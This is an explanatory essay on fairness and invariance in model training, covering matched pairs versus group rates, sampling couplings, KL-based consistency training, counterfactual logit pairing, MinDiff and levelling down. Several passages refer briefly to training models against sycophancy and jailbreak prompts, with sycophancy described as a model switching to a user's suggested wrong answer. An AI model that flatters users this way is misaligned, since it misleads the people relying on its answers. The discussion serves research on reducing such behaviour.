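Later methods try to erase an attribute from the representations of a trained model. Many of them only prevent linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, from recovering the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that attributes remain partly recoverable even with earlier methods designed against nonlinear classifiers.

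*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) comes closer to complete removal. The researchers tested their erased representations with three further kinds of classifier. On a set of professional biographies, these classifiers identified gender with 54.3 to 56.8% accuracy, versus 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on the person's profession stayed between 73 and 75%. On the mention task with tweets, one classifier reached 52.9% and another 57.3% on the same representations, against a baseline of 50.1%, so testing with only the first would have greatly underestimated how much information remained.

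Removing all information about an attribute is sometimes impossible without harming the task. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan et al., 2022) analyzes cases in which the label and the attribute depend on each other. If men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones, anyone who knew a tweet's sentiment could guess the author's gender correctly 80% of the time. A representation that preserves sentiment perfectly must therefore reveal something about gender.

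Even completely removing a cue from a representation wouldn't guarantee that the model treats matched inputs alike. If the representation were the output in Fawkes and Evans's XOR example, no attacker could recover the cue from it, yet the two inputs in every matched pair would have different representations.

### Differences too rare for the sample

Neither target penalizes a difference that doesn't appear in the data. Suppose the user's opinion triggers a dangerous answer on one question in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing no such question. A developer would need about 30,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

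Matched pairs are better than group averages at revealing somewhat more common faults. If the opinion turns ten right answers in 1,000 into wrong ones, the answers differ in ten pairs, and a developer can read each of them. The error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which is hard to detect if the two groups contain different questions. A model with a true error rate of 20% in both groups would then show a gap of 2 points or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

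Subgroup audits can also miss severe unfairness to a small group when they weight unfairness by group size. Suppose a model fails on every input from a group that makes up 1% of the data, and its overall error rate is 20%. Under the definition of Kearns and colleagues, the group's unfairness is only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* therefore also reports the worst group's error without that weighting, although estimates for very small groups are less reliable.

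The table gives the expected results for 1,000 pairs.

| Fault | Gap in error rates | Pairs with different answers | Target that registers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion turns 200 right answers wrong | 20 points | 200 | Both |
| The opinion causes 200 errors and corrects 200 others | 0 | 400 | Paired |
| The same 400 changes, in opposite directions for medicine and law | 0 by opinion or topic alone; 40 points within each topic | 400 | Paired; aggregate only if it compares combinations |
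| The same 200 wrong answers with and without the opinion | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| More errors on questions from non-native speakers, which no pair varies | 0 by opinion; 20 points by type of English | 0 | Aggregate, if the developer recorded the type of English |
| Same answers, but different reasoning or internal states | 0 | 0 | Neither, unless the loss measures them |
| The opinion turns 10 right answers wrong | 1 point, easily lost in chance variation | 10 | Paired |
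| The opinion changes one answer in 10,000 | Usually 0 | Usually 0 | Usually neither |

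## How each target treats a model that samples its answers

The previous section assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When a model samples its answers instead, the randomness averages out in group rates, but same-sample matching penalizes it, as Model C showed.

### Why identical samples are the wrong target

Suppose an invariant model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 on both the clean and the wrapped prompt. Two independent answers are both A with probability 0.49 and both B with probability 0.09, so they differ 42% of the time.

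Penalizing these mismatches makes the model's answers less varied. If it answers A with probability p on both prompts, the mismatch rate is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. At p = 0.7, each extra percentage point for A lowers the mismatch rate by about 0.8 points. Training therefore pushes the model toward always giving the answer that is already more common, which is A if p starts above 0.5 and B if it starts below, even if that answer is wrong.

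A task loss can limit this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the answer is A 70% of the time in the training data, and the developer adds the mismatch rate to the log loss with a weight of 1. The combined loss is then lowest when p is about 0.87, and any positive weight would move that value above 0.7.

The penalty can create the dependence it was meant to remove. Suppose the developer freezes the clean prompt's probabilities at 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for the other answer, and trains only the response to the wrapped prompt. If the model answers A to the wrapped prompt with probability q, the mismatch rate is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. The trained model therefore always answers A when the user states an opinion, but only 70% of the time otherwise.

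The table compares this measure with three distances between distributions. The clean prompt stays at 0.7 throughout.

| Chance of A on the wrapped prompt | Total variation | KL(clean, wrapped) | KL(wrapped, clean) | Mismatch of independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | infinite | 0.357 | 0.30 |

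Total variation and both KL divergences are zero only for the invariant model. The mismatch rate prefers two models that respond to the cue.

### Sharing the randomness

Much of the 50% mismatch in the second row arises because the developer draws the two answers separately. The developer could instead draw one random number u, uniformly from 0 to 1, and use it for both answers. The answer to the clean prompt would be A if u is below 0.7, and the answer to the wrapped prompt would be A if u is below 0.5. Each prompt would keep its own probabilities, but the answers would differ only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens 20% of the time.

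A *coupling* is a method of drawing from two distributions jointly. No coupling can bring the mismatch rate below 20% here, because the clean answer is A 20 percentage points more often than the wrapped answer is. In general, the lowest achievable mismatch rate equals the total variation between the two distributions, a standard result that *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) takes as its starting point. A penalty on this lowest rate would not penalize the invariant 70/30 model, since its total variation is zero.

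Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into intervals works less well with thousands of possible tokens, because a change in one token's probability shifts the intervals of all the tokens after it. *Gumbel-max sampling* avoids this by giving each token its own random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The sampler adds each number to the logarithm of its token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

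Suppose the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. On the clean prompt, A scores −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 and B scores −1.20 + 0.6 = −0.60, so the model answers A. On the wrapped prompt, both logarithms are −0.69, so A scores −0.49 and B scores −0.09, and the model answers B. Over many draws, the two answers differ 20% of the time, the lowest rate possible.

With more than two answers, Gumbel-max sampling can fail to reach that minimum. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two samples agree with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation. At a total variation of 0.2, the samples agree at least 67% of the time, while the best possible rate is 80%. No method that draws each sample without seeing the other distribution can guarantee more than this bound. In their experiments with language models, Gumbel-max sampling often came close to the best possible rate.

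In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use shared randomness to test what a model would have written if part of the text had been different. They save the state of the random number generator at each step, change the text, and generate the rest again with the same random numbers. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, and they renamed her Maeve. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random numbers. Reusing the old ones kept the opening the same, but the plot still changed. Lyra loses her treasure, while Maeve gets back her lost love. Since the random numbers were the same, the new name must have changed the model's probabilities.

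Small changes in probability add up over a long text. If the total variation distance is 1% at each token, even the best token-by-token coupling makes two 100-token responses identical only 37% of the time.

Chatzi and colleagues also had the model generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries. Most of the men had the same or lower incomes after being changed to women, and most of the women had the same or higher incomes after being changed to men. The original men and women had equal median incomes, so comparing medians would have missed the effect.

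These results depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose a model gives A and B equal chances on both prompts. One sampler might answer A whenever its random number u is below 0.5, so its answer never changes with the cue. Another might reverse that rule for wrapped prompts, so its answer always changes, as in the XOR example. Both samplers give the same probabilities, so no number of separate samples could distinguish them.

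Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max sampling because it rules out such reversals. If the model drew A when the odds were 0.6 to 0.4, it will draw A again when the odds are 0.7 to 0.3 and the random numbers are the same. They call this property *counterfactual stability* and acknowledge that it may not suit every application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally produced. A developer who has only the finished text can still use the method, because *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable random numbers afterwards.

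### Training on the model's own answers

The training methods for language models avoid the mismatch penalty by scoring answers with probabilities. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tune a model on its own answers to clean prompts, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the target answer on the wrapped prompt. Averaged over many sampled targets,

average loss = entropy of the clean distribution + KL(clean, wrapped)

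*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one answer is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin. For the clean prompt, where the two answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.611. If the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on the wrapped prompt, the average loss is 0.693, and the extra 0.082 is the KL divergence from the table. The model can remove that extra loss only by reproducing the 70/30 split, so this loss preserves the variety in its answers, which the mismatch penalty removes.

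That argument requires the targets to be ordinary random samples. For their fine-tuning baseline on sycophancy, Han and colleagues generated one answer per question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and paired that answer with every biased version of the question. The 70/30 model would produce A as the target every time, and training on those targets would push it toward always answering A. Using one random answer per question carries a similar risk if the model memorizes it.

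KL(clean, wrapped), which puts the distribution the model should imitate first, is called *forward KL*. Han and colleagues propose a method that uses *reverse KL*, or KL(wrapped, clean), and has a frozen copy score the model's own answers. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two divergences give nearly the same training signal when the distributions are already close.

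They differ when the model can't match its target exactly. Suppose a limited model can't tell two wrapped questions apart, so it must answer both with the same probabilities. On the clean versions, it answers A 99% of the time for one question and 50% for the other.

| | Chance of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Target for one question | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Target for the other question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
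| Average of the targets | – | 0.37 |
| Best single answer under forward KL | 0.745 | 0.57 |
| Best single answer under reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.31 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to an answer that the target often gives, so the model spreads its probability out. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for giving answers that the target rarely gives, so here the model avoids B. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the average entropy of a model fully trained with forward KL exceeds its target's by exactly the remaining KL divergence. The table's values match this, apart from rounding: the target's average entropy is 0.37, the average remaining divergence is 0.19, and the model's average entropy is 0.57. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but their simulations show that it can raise entropy when the target is very hard to match.

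An experiment that trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems confirmed the usual pattern. Forward KL raised the small model's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training text came from the small model or a larger one. Training on the small model's own text raised entropy slightly, so reverse KL causes the drop seen in methods like the one Han and colleagues use.

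### What happens to variety in practice

Irpan and colleagues compared jailbreak responses after two kinds of consistency training. The model trained on output tokens refused more directly. The model trained on internal activations gave more explanations and more often played along with a role while withholding the harmful content. They suggest this may be because training on specific tokens encourages "lower-entropy responses", but they didn't measure entropy.

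Zucchet and Linderman found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy in every case they examined, because the fine-tuning data had little variety. If they are right, forward KL need not be the cause of a loss of variety. The targets in the jailbreak experiment were refusals, which tend to resemble each other, so a model that matched them perfectly would become less varied on jailbreak prompts, which is what the developer asked for. A loss of variety on harmless prompts would be more worrying.

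Researchers have measured diversity more closely in *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) used reverse KL to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate one with 8 billion. The teacher had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. A solution could often continue in several ways at these high-entropy tokens. Adding forward KL only where the teacher was uncertain kept more of the variety and raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size.

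In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) found that self-distillation matched or beat reinforcement learning on average accuracy but produced less diverse solutions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, cites that paper's figures for one model, whose success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The solution shown to the teacher is usually a common one, so training makes common solutions even more common.

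These findings apply only partly to consistency training. Jin and colleagues used a student much smaller than its teacher, whereas Han and colleagues start with two copies of the same model. When Han and colleagues train against sycophancy and jailbreaks, the teacher also gets less information than the student, so it has no sample solution to narrow its answers. Their safety-awareness training is closer to self-distillation, because the teacher gets a safety fact that the student doesn't.

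Han and colleagues' frozen teacher also prevents one kind of collapse. When Zucchet and Linderman updated the teacher along with the student, any variety the student lost was also missing from its next target. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the current student. A slowly updated teacher prevented the collapse under a mixture of the two divergences.

More entropy is not always better. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), training on the student's own text broke down under forward KL, while reverse KL kept entropy stable and performed best. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that forward KL became small partway through training because teacher and student both assigned nearly equal probability to every possible token, which produces nonsense.

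Entropy is also an imperfect measure of diversity. Robert and Qader note that the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained by reinforcement learning, even though its solutions were less diverse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.89 between entropy and variety of wording during the training of one model. These findings can both be true, since a model can phrase one solution in many ways. To learn whether consistency training narrows a model's answers, a developer should therefore compare the answers themselves, on both clean and wrapped prompts.

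### Reading an agreement rate

Han and colleagues define their invariance rate using one sampled answer to each prompt in a pair. If they had tested the model by sampling, randomness would have limited the score. An invariant model that splits its answers 70/30 on every question would score 58% on average. If it were certain on half the questions and split 70/30 on the rest, it would score 79%. To score higher on average, the model would have to vary its answers less or respond to the cue.

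They tested the models at temperature 0, which removes this limit. Their results table gives invariance rates of 86.7%, 89.5% and 90.3% after training, although their text says that all three exceed 88%. Random sampling therefore can't explain why about one pair in ten still disagreed. But the user's opinion may not have drawn the model toward the suggested answer in all those pairs, because any added sentence could change the model's written reasoning. Adding a neutral sentence instead of an opinion would show how often this happens.

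Testing at temperature 0 also misses changes users would notice. If the chance of A falls from 0.7 to 0.51, the most likely answer is still A, so the pair counts as a match. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the pair counts as a mismatch even though users would hardly notice the change.

A developer who tests with sampling can correct for chance by asking each version more than once:

excess mismatch = mismatch between versions − average mismatch within each version

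For the prompts at 0.7 and 0.5, this is 0.50 − (0.42 + 0.50)/2 = 0.04. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It equals half of MMD² with a kernel that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes a similar comparison for open-ended text. The researchers collected 20 responses to each of 150 prompts from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to paraphrases. The first figure is the baseline for interpreting the second, because responses differ even when the prompt stays the same.

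Independent samples can also make a model's errors appear to cancel. Suppose A is the right answer, and the model gives it with probability 0.7 without the opinion and 0.5 with it. The opinion then appears to turn a right answer into a wrong one in 35% of pairs and a wrong answer into a right one in 15%. With shared randomness, the figures are 20% and 0%, so the apparent corrections were all due to chance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) derives the formulas behind these figures for comparing two models, and the same calculation works for one model on two prompts.

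### The cost of measuring each target

A developer can estimate a group's rate from one answer per input, but detecting a small difference between groups takes many inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts and 6% of wrapped ones. The developer would need a little over 8,000 separate inputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

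Matched pairs and shared randomness can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the best case, the cue only ever adds misbehavior, so the two answers differ in 1% of pairs and always in the same direction. About 800 pairs are enough in that case. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found smaller reductions when comparing models on multiple-choice questions. Shared randomness cut the number of samples by 40% in one comparison and by up to 75% for very similar models, but hardly helped when the models were very different.

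To detect a change from 0.7 to 0.5 in the chance of A between two versions of a particular question, a developer needs about 90 answers to each version, or 180,000 answers for 1,000 questions. Detecting a change from 5% to 6% on a single question takes as many samples as detecting it across a whole group.

If the model replies with a single letter, a developer with access to the model's probabilities can read the probability of each letter directly instead of sampling many answers. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The developer would have to estimate that sum by sampling many lines of reasoning.

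Training needs fewer samples per question than checking each question does, because it needs only an average over many pairs. Han and colleagues compute a log ratio that, summed over a sampled response, gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL divergence for that prompt. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of prompts. Similarly, two answers to each version are enough to estimate the average excess mismatch across a large set of pairs, but not to identify which questions are responsible.

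### Fair lotteries and hidden inputs

Per-input distribution matching gives matched inputs the same chance of each answer, but the sampled answers can still differ. If a lender gives Ana and Ben the same 70% chance of a loan, Ana may get one while Ben doesn't. This seems acceptable when the lender doesn't have enough money for everyone, Ana and Ben have equally good claims, and the draw doesn't depend on who they are. Different answers seem harmless when a model writes poems for two users.

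When one of the possible outcomes is unacceptable, the developer needs a limit on the harmful behavior itself as well as an invariance requirement. A model that gives dangerous instructions 1% of the time, with or without a jailbreak prompt, is perfectly invariant, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them at least once.

The random draw must also be independent of the applicant. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same answer. If the lender computes the seed from the applicant's name, the draw depends on the input, and an applicant whose name gives a bad draw will be rejected every time they apply.

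Language models can get their variety from the input in a similar way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a method for models that answer survey questions as imaginary people. The method varies the prompt each time the same imaginary person is asked a question. On questions where this made the answers more varied, it also brought their distribution closer to real survey results. The effect came from changes to the prompt's meaning, while superficial changes added almost no variety. Some of the variation in the pooled answers therefore comes from what each prompt says, even though the answers may look like random draws from a population.

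A developer can look for the source of random-looking variation in a model's answers by running the same input several times with new seeds. If the answer changes, at least some of the variation comes from the sampler. If it stays the same while answers to similar inputs vary, differences between the inputs cause the variation. The developer can then change only the cue and keep the rest of the input fixed, including the application number and incidental wording.

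## What experiments in fairness found

Researchers at Google developed a training penalty for each target, and Google later offered both for classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) penalized changes in a comment's score when an identity term is swapped. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) penalized differences between two groups' score distributions. The networks were small by later standards, but Garg and colleagues measured pair gaps and group gaps on the same models, so their results show directly whether training toward one target helps with the other.

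### Two penalties

Words such as "gay" appeared unusually often in comments that raters had labeled toxic. An ordinary classifier trained on those labels gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. *Counterfactual logit pairing*, or CLP, adds a term for such pairs:

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x′ is the comment with a different identity term, and g is the logit, log[p/(1 − p)], of the toxicity score p. If the two comments scored 0.98 and 0.02, their logits would be about 3.9 and −3.9, and the pair would add 7.8λ to the loss.

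Prost and colleagues call their method *MinDiff*. Its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of scores:

total loss = task loss + λ × MMD(scores of harmless examples in group 0, scores of harmless examples in group 1)

MinDiff compares only harmless examples, so it aims at equal false positive rates, one of the two conditions of equalized odds. It doesn't need matched pairs, and it needs group labels for only some of the training examples and none once the model is in use. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, explain that needing few labels mattered at Google because most data carries no demographic information. Google had also tried adversarial training, but the models degenerated too often.

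The public test of MinDiff used census records instead of text. A small network predicted which of about 40,000 people earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, it was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MinDiff reduced the gap to below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. An earlier penalty on the correlation between group and score didn't reduce the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% as the gap shrank. Prost and colleagues suspect that this penalty matched only the mean and variance of the scores.

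Prost and colleagues also tried both penalties on a production classifier at Google. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MinDiff, which is a large improvement but still a substantial gap. They didn't report whether individual predictions changed when only group membership did.

### What pair matching did to group gaps

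Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested fairness on comments from another forum. They swapped 35 identity terms during training and held out 12 others. They compared CLP with two simpler methods. One, which they call blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The other adds swapped copies of comments to the training data and keeps the original labels.

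In the table, the pair gap is the average change in a nontoxic comment's score after a swap. The second-to-last column gives the average difference between identity terms in the share of nontoxic comments the classifier lets through, and the last column gives the same difference for the share of toxic comments it catches.

| Training method | Pair gap, trained terms | Pair gap, held-out terms | Group gap, nontoxic comments | Group gap, toxic comments |
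|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

A light CLP penalty improved every measure. A heavy penalty nearly eliminated the pair gap and halved the group gap on nontoxic comments, but it widened the group gap on toxic comments by more than a third. The area under the ROC curve, the standard measure of overall performance, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these changes.

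Penalizing a classifier for treating matched comments differently can make it miss toxic ones, partly because some pairs should get different answers. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that ignores the identity term will misjudge one of them. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the heavily penalized one missed. In 27 of them, swapping the identity term should have changed the answer. The penalized model caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one missed, and swapping the term should not have changed the answer in any of those.

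Applying the penalty only to nontoxic comments, where such pairs are rarer, did not solve the problem. With λ = 1, the average score change on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as on nontoxic ones. The network had learned nearly identical internal representations for the different identity terms and used them in all comments. The penalty helped much less with terms the developer hadn't listed. Even the heaviest penalty reduced the pair gap for those terms only from 0.091 to 0.076.

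### Google's advice, and later use

Google released MinDiff in its TensorFlow Model Remediation library in 2020 and added CLP in 2023 (Radharapu, 2023, *Counterfactual Logit Pairing*). TensorFlow's overview recommends MinDiff when a model should predict the preferred label equally well for every group, and CLP when its prediction should be the same for both inputs in a pair. The *Fairness* lesson in Google's machine learning course likewise says that the choice depends on the use case.

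TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* advises against using CLP where an identity term legitimately changes the answer, or to make predictions about people by altering their identity. It also warns that CLP may affect group performance and suggests MinDiff as a remedy. The results on toxic comments support that warning, but they don't show that adding MinDiff would fix the problem. The version of MinDiff that compares only harmless examples would not address it directly.

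MinDiff has since become a standard baseline. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a paper on making closed language models fairer by adjusting their outputs, includes its own implementation of MinDiff with the original kernel settings. With more than two groups, this implementation matches each group's scores to the overall distribution.

### Whether each target works against the other

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that adjusting a finished model's scores to reach demographic parity unavoidably conflicts with treating matched inputs alike, because removing a gap between groups requires treating some equal scores differently according to group. Suppose scores average 0.6 in Group 1 and 0.5 in Group 2, and the developer adds 0.1 to every score in Group 2. If two applicants, one from each group, have identical features and an original score of 0.55, the applicant in Group 1 stays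 at 0.55 and the applicant in Group 2 moves to 0.65.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that identical features mean the same thing in both groups. In the earlier red-car example, subtracting the effect of group membership made the insurer's price fair to each driver.

The review cites a theoretical paper by Xu and Strohmer as showing that, under common conditions, the two kinds of fairness are compatible only in trivial cases. It also cites a 2022 thesis by Wanying Zhou as evidence that improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse in practice. Other methods it describes penalize both kinds of unfairness and sometimes reduce both, as light CLP did. The review provides little evidence about how often the conflict arises in text, because nine of the 16 works it tabulates use the same census data as Prost and colleagues, and language tasks remain largely underrepresented,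 according to the review.

Leininger and colleagues think the conflict comes from the data. They imagine a world in which a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect, direct or indirect, on the outcome. In that world, groups would repay loans at equal rates, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity could all hold at once, and people who were alike would receive the same decision. The researchers transform real data to approximate this world. In simulations and on US mortgage records, models trained on the transformed data satisfied several fairness criteria without losing accuracy.

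That accuracy is measured against outcomes in the imagined world. A developer may reasonably prefer those outcomes if past discrimination caused the entire difference in repayment. But a lender still depends on repayment in the actual world, and it can't use the method to determine how much of the difference discrimination caused.

### Equal rates as a hidden matching of people

In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) connect the targets in a more practical way. They prove that every model with identical score distributions in two groups implicitly matches the members of one group with members of the other, and gives matched people the same score. When the groups are the same size, ranking each group by score and pairing people of equal rank gives the match.

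Suppose three men and three women apply for a job, and two models assign the following chances of an interview.

| Applicant | Test result | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Man 2 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man 3 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Woman 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Woman 2 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman 3 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both models satisfy demographic parity exactly. Model F matches the weakest man with the weakest woman and the strongest with the strongest, so test results within each pair differ by 10 points. Model G matches the strongest man with the weakest woman. Test results within its pairs differ by 30 points on average, and it treats the strongest woman much worse than the strongest man. Kim and colleagues measure match quality by the average squared distance within pairs, which is 100 for Model F and about 1,167 for Model G.

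They also prove a converse. If a developer chooses any complete matching of the two groups and trains the model to give matched people similar scores, the groups' average scores can differ by no more than the average difference within the pairs. The developer can therefore pick a good match first, such as the one with the smallest total squared distance, and penalize

average of |score of person − score of their match|

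With the sensible match, this penalty is 0 for Model F and (0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4 for Model G. A penalty on the gap between group averages would be 0 for both. The method therefore resembles pair matching during training but guarantees a group result. Each pair consists of two real people with different qualifications.

Kim and colleagues compared it with three methods that pursue only group parity, using four datasets of personal records. On each dataset, they adjusted every method to reach about the same gap between the two groups. They then changed only each person's recorded group and counted how often the predicted label changed.

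| Dataset | Matching | Three group-only methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 6.5% | 8.5%, 9.8%, 10.1% |
| German (credit) | 3.5% | 5.0%, 5.6%, 6.8% |
| Dutch (census) | 2.0% | 4.8%, 7.9%, 8.6% |
| Bank (marketing) | 2.8% | 2.2%, 7.3%, 8.9% |

Models with the same group gap could differ by a factor of four in how often they changed a person's label. Matching did best on three datasets and second best on the fourth, with accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the most accurate rival's. It also helped within some subgroups that were not specified in training. Among married people in the Dutch data, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 20 points with matching and 24 to 37 points with the other methods. Among unmarried people, one rival did slightly better than matching.

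These results are encouraging for a developer without true pairs, though changing only the recorded group is a narrow test. The method also still requires deciding which people are similar. Distance between raw features is a convenient measure, and Kim and colleagues show that it identifies a person's causal counterpart under a simple linear model, but few real populations are likely to fit such a model. They also propose a second way of matching that also favors pairs with the same true label. On the US census data, it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% at one level of parity and slightly reduced violations of equalized odds, but the people it matched were less alike.

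Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, combine a group penalty with one calculated for each input. For each person, they calculate how much each feature contributes to the score, first relative to the average man with the same true label and then relative to the average woman with that label. Training penalizes the difference between these two explanations of the score. Compared with six existing methods, this made explanations much more consistent while keeping accuracy competitive. However, the penalty mostly affects features whose averages differ between the groups, and some of those features may be legitimate reasons for a decision.

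### Closing a gap by making things worse

All these penalties push a model to shrink a difference, which it can do by treating the better-off side worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and argue that it is common in fairness methods.

The main example is cancer screening. Suppose a system detects 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. The developer makes it flag Black patients more readily, which raises their detection rate to 80%, but going further would cause too many false alarms. The developer can close the remaining 10-point gap by lowering detection among white patients to 80%, but the system would then miss ten more of every hundred cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

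Developers seldom deliberately choose to equalize two groups by lowering one as well as raising the other. They usually look for the most accurate model that meets an equality constraint, and changing the least confident predictions, which occur in both groups, loses the least accuracy. Raising one group's average by 10 points and lowering the other's by 10 therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group's by 20, which would mean overriding predictions made with higher confidence.

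Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with three group criteria and a slightly more flexible model. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods reduced average detection rates in every group. Reports often give only the remaining gap between groups, which doesn't show how each group's rate changed.

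The objection applies only where one group's loss doesn't benefit the other. If a lender has money for 650 loans, giving fewer to Group 1 frees some for Group 2. But missing a cancer in one patient doesn't help detect it in another. For cases like cancer screening, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. A minimum of 80% would require the first change to the screening system but not the second.

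They criticize group measures, but the scores Garg and colleagues published show that the criticism applies to pairs too. The table gives toxicity scores for four harmless sentences. The researchers treated scores above 0.5 as toxic when they measured error rates.

| Sentence | Ordinary | Placeholder | CLP, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
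| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The ordinary model wrongly flags one of the four sentences. The placeholder model treats all four identically and flags all of them. CLP treats them almost as equally and flags none. A pair gap of zero can occur with either result, so a developer has to look at the scores to know which one training produced.

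CLP's penalty falls by the same amount whichever of the two scores moves toward the other, so only the task loss pushes the model toward the better outcome. A developer can strengthen that push by deciding in advance which member of the pair is right, as Han and colleagues do with their frozen copy. When the pair is an applicant and their counterpart in another group, there is often no agreed standard for deciding this, because either decision could be the mistaken one.

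### Swapping names in a chatbot

Researchers have long used name swaps to test people for bias. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to ChatGPT, which at the time had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Beutel had also worked on CLP and MinDiff.

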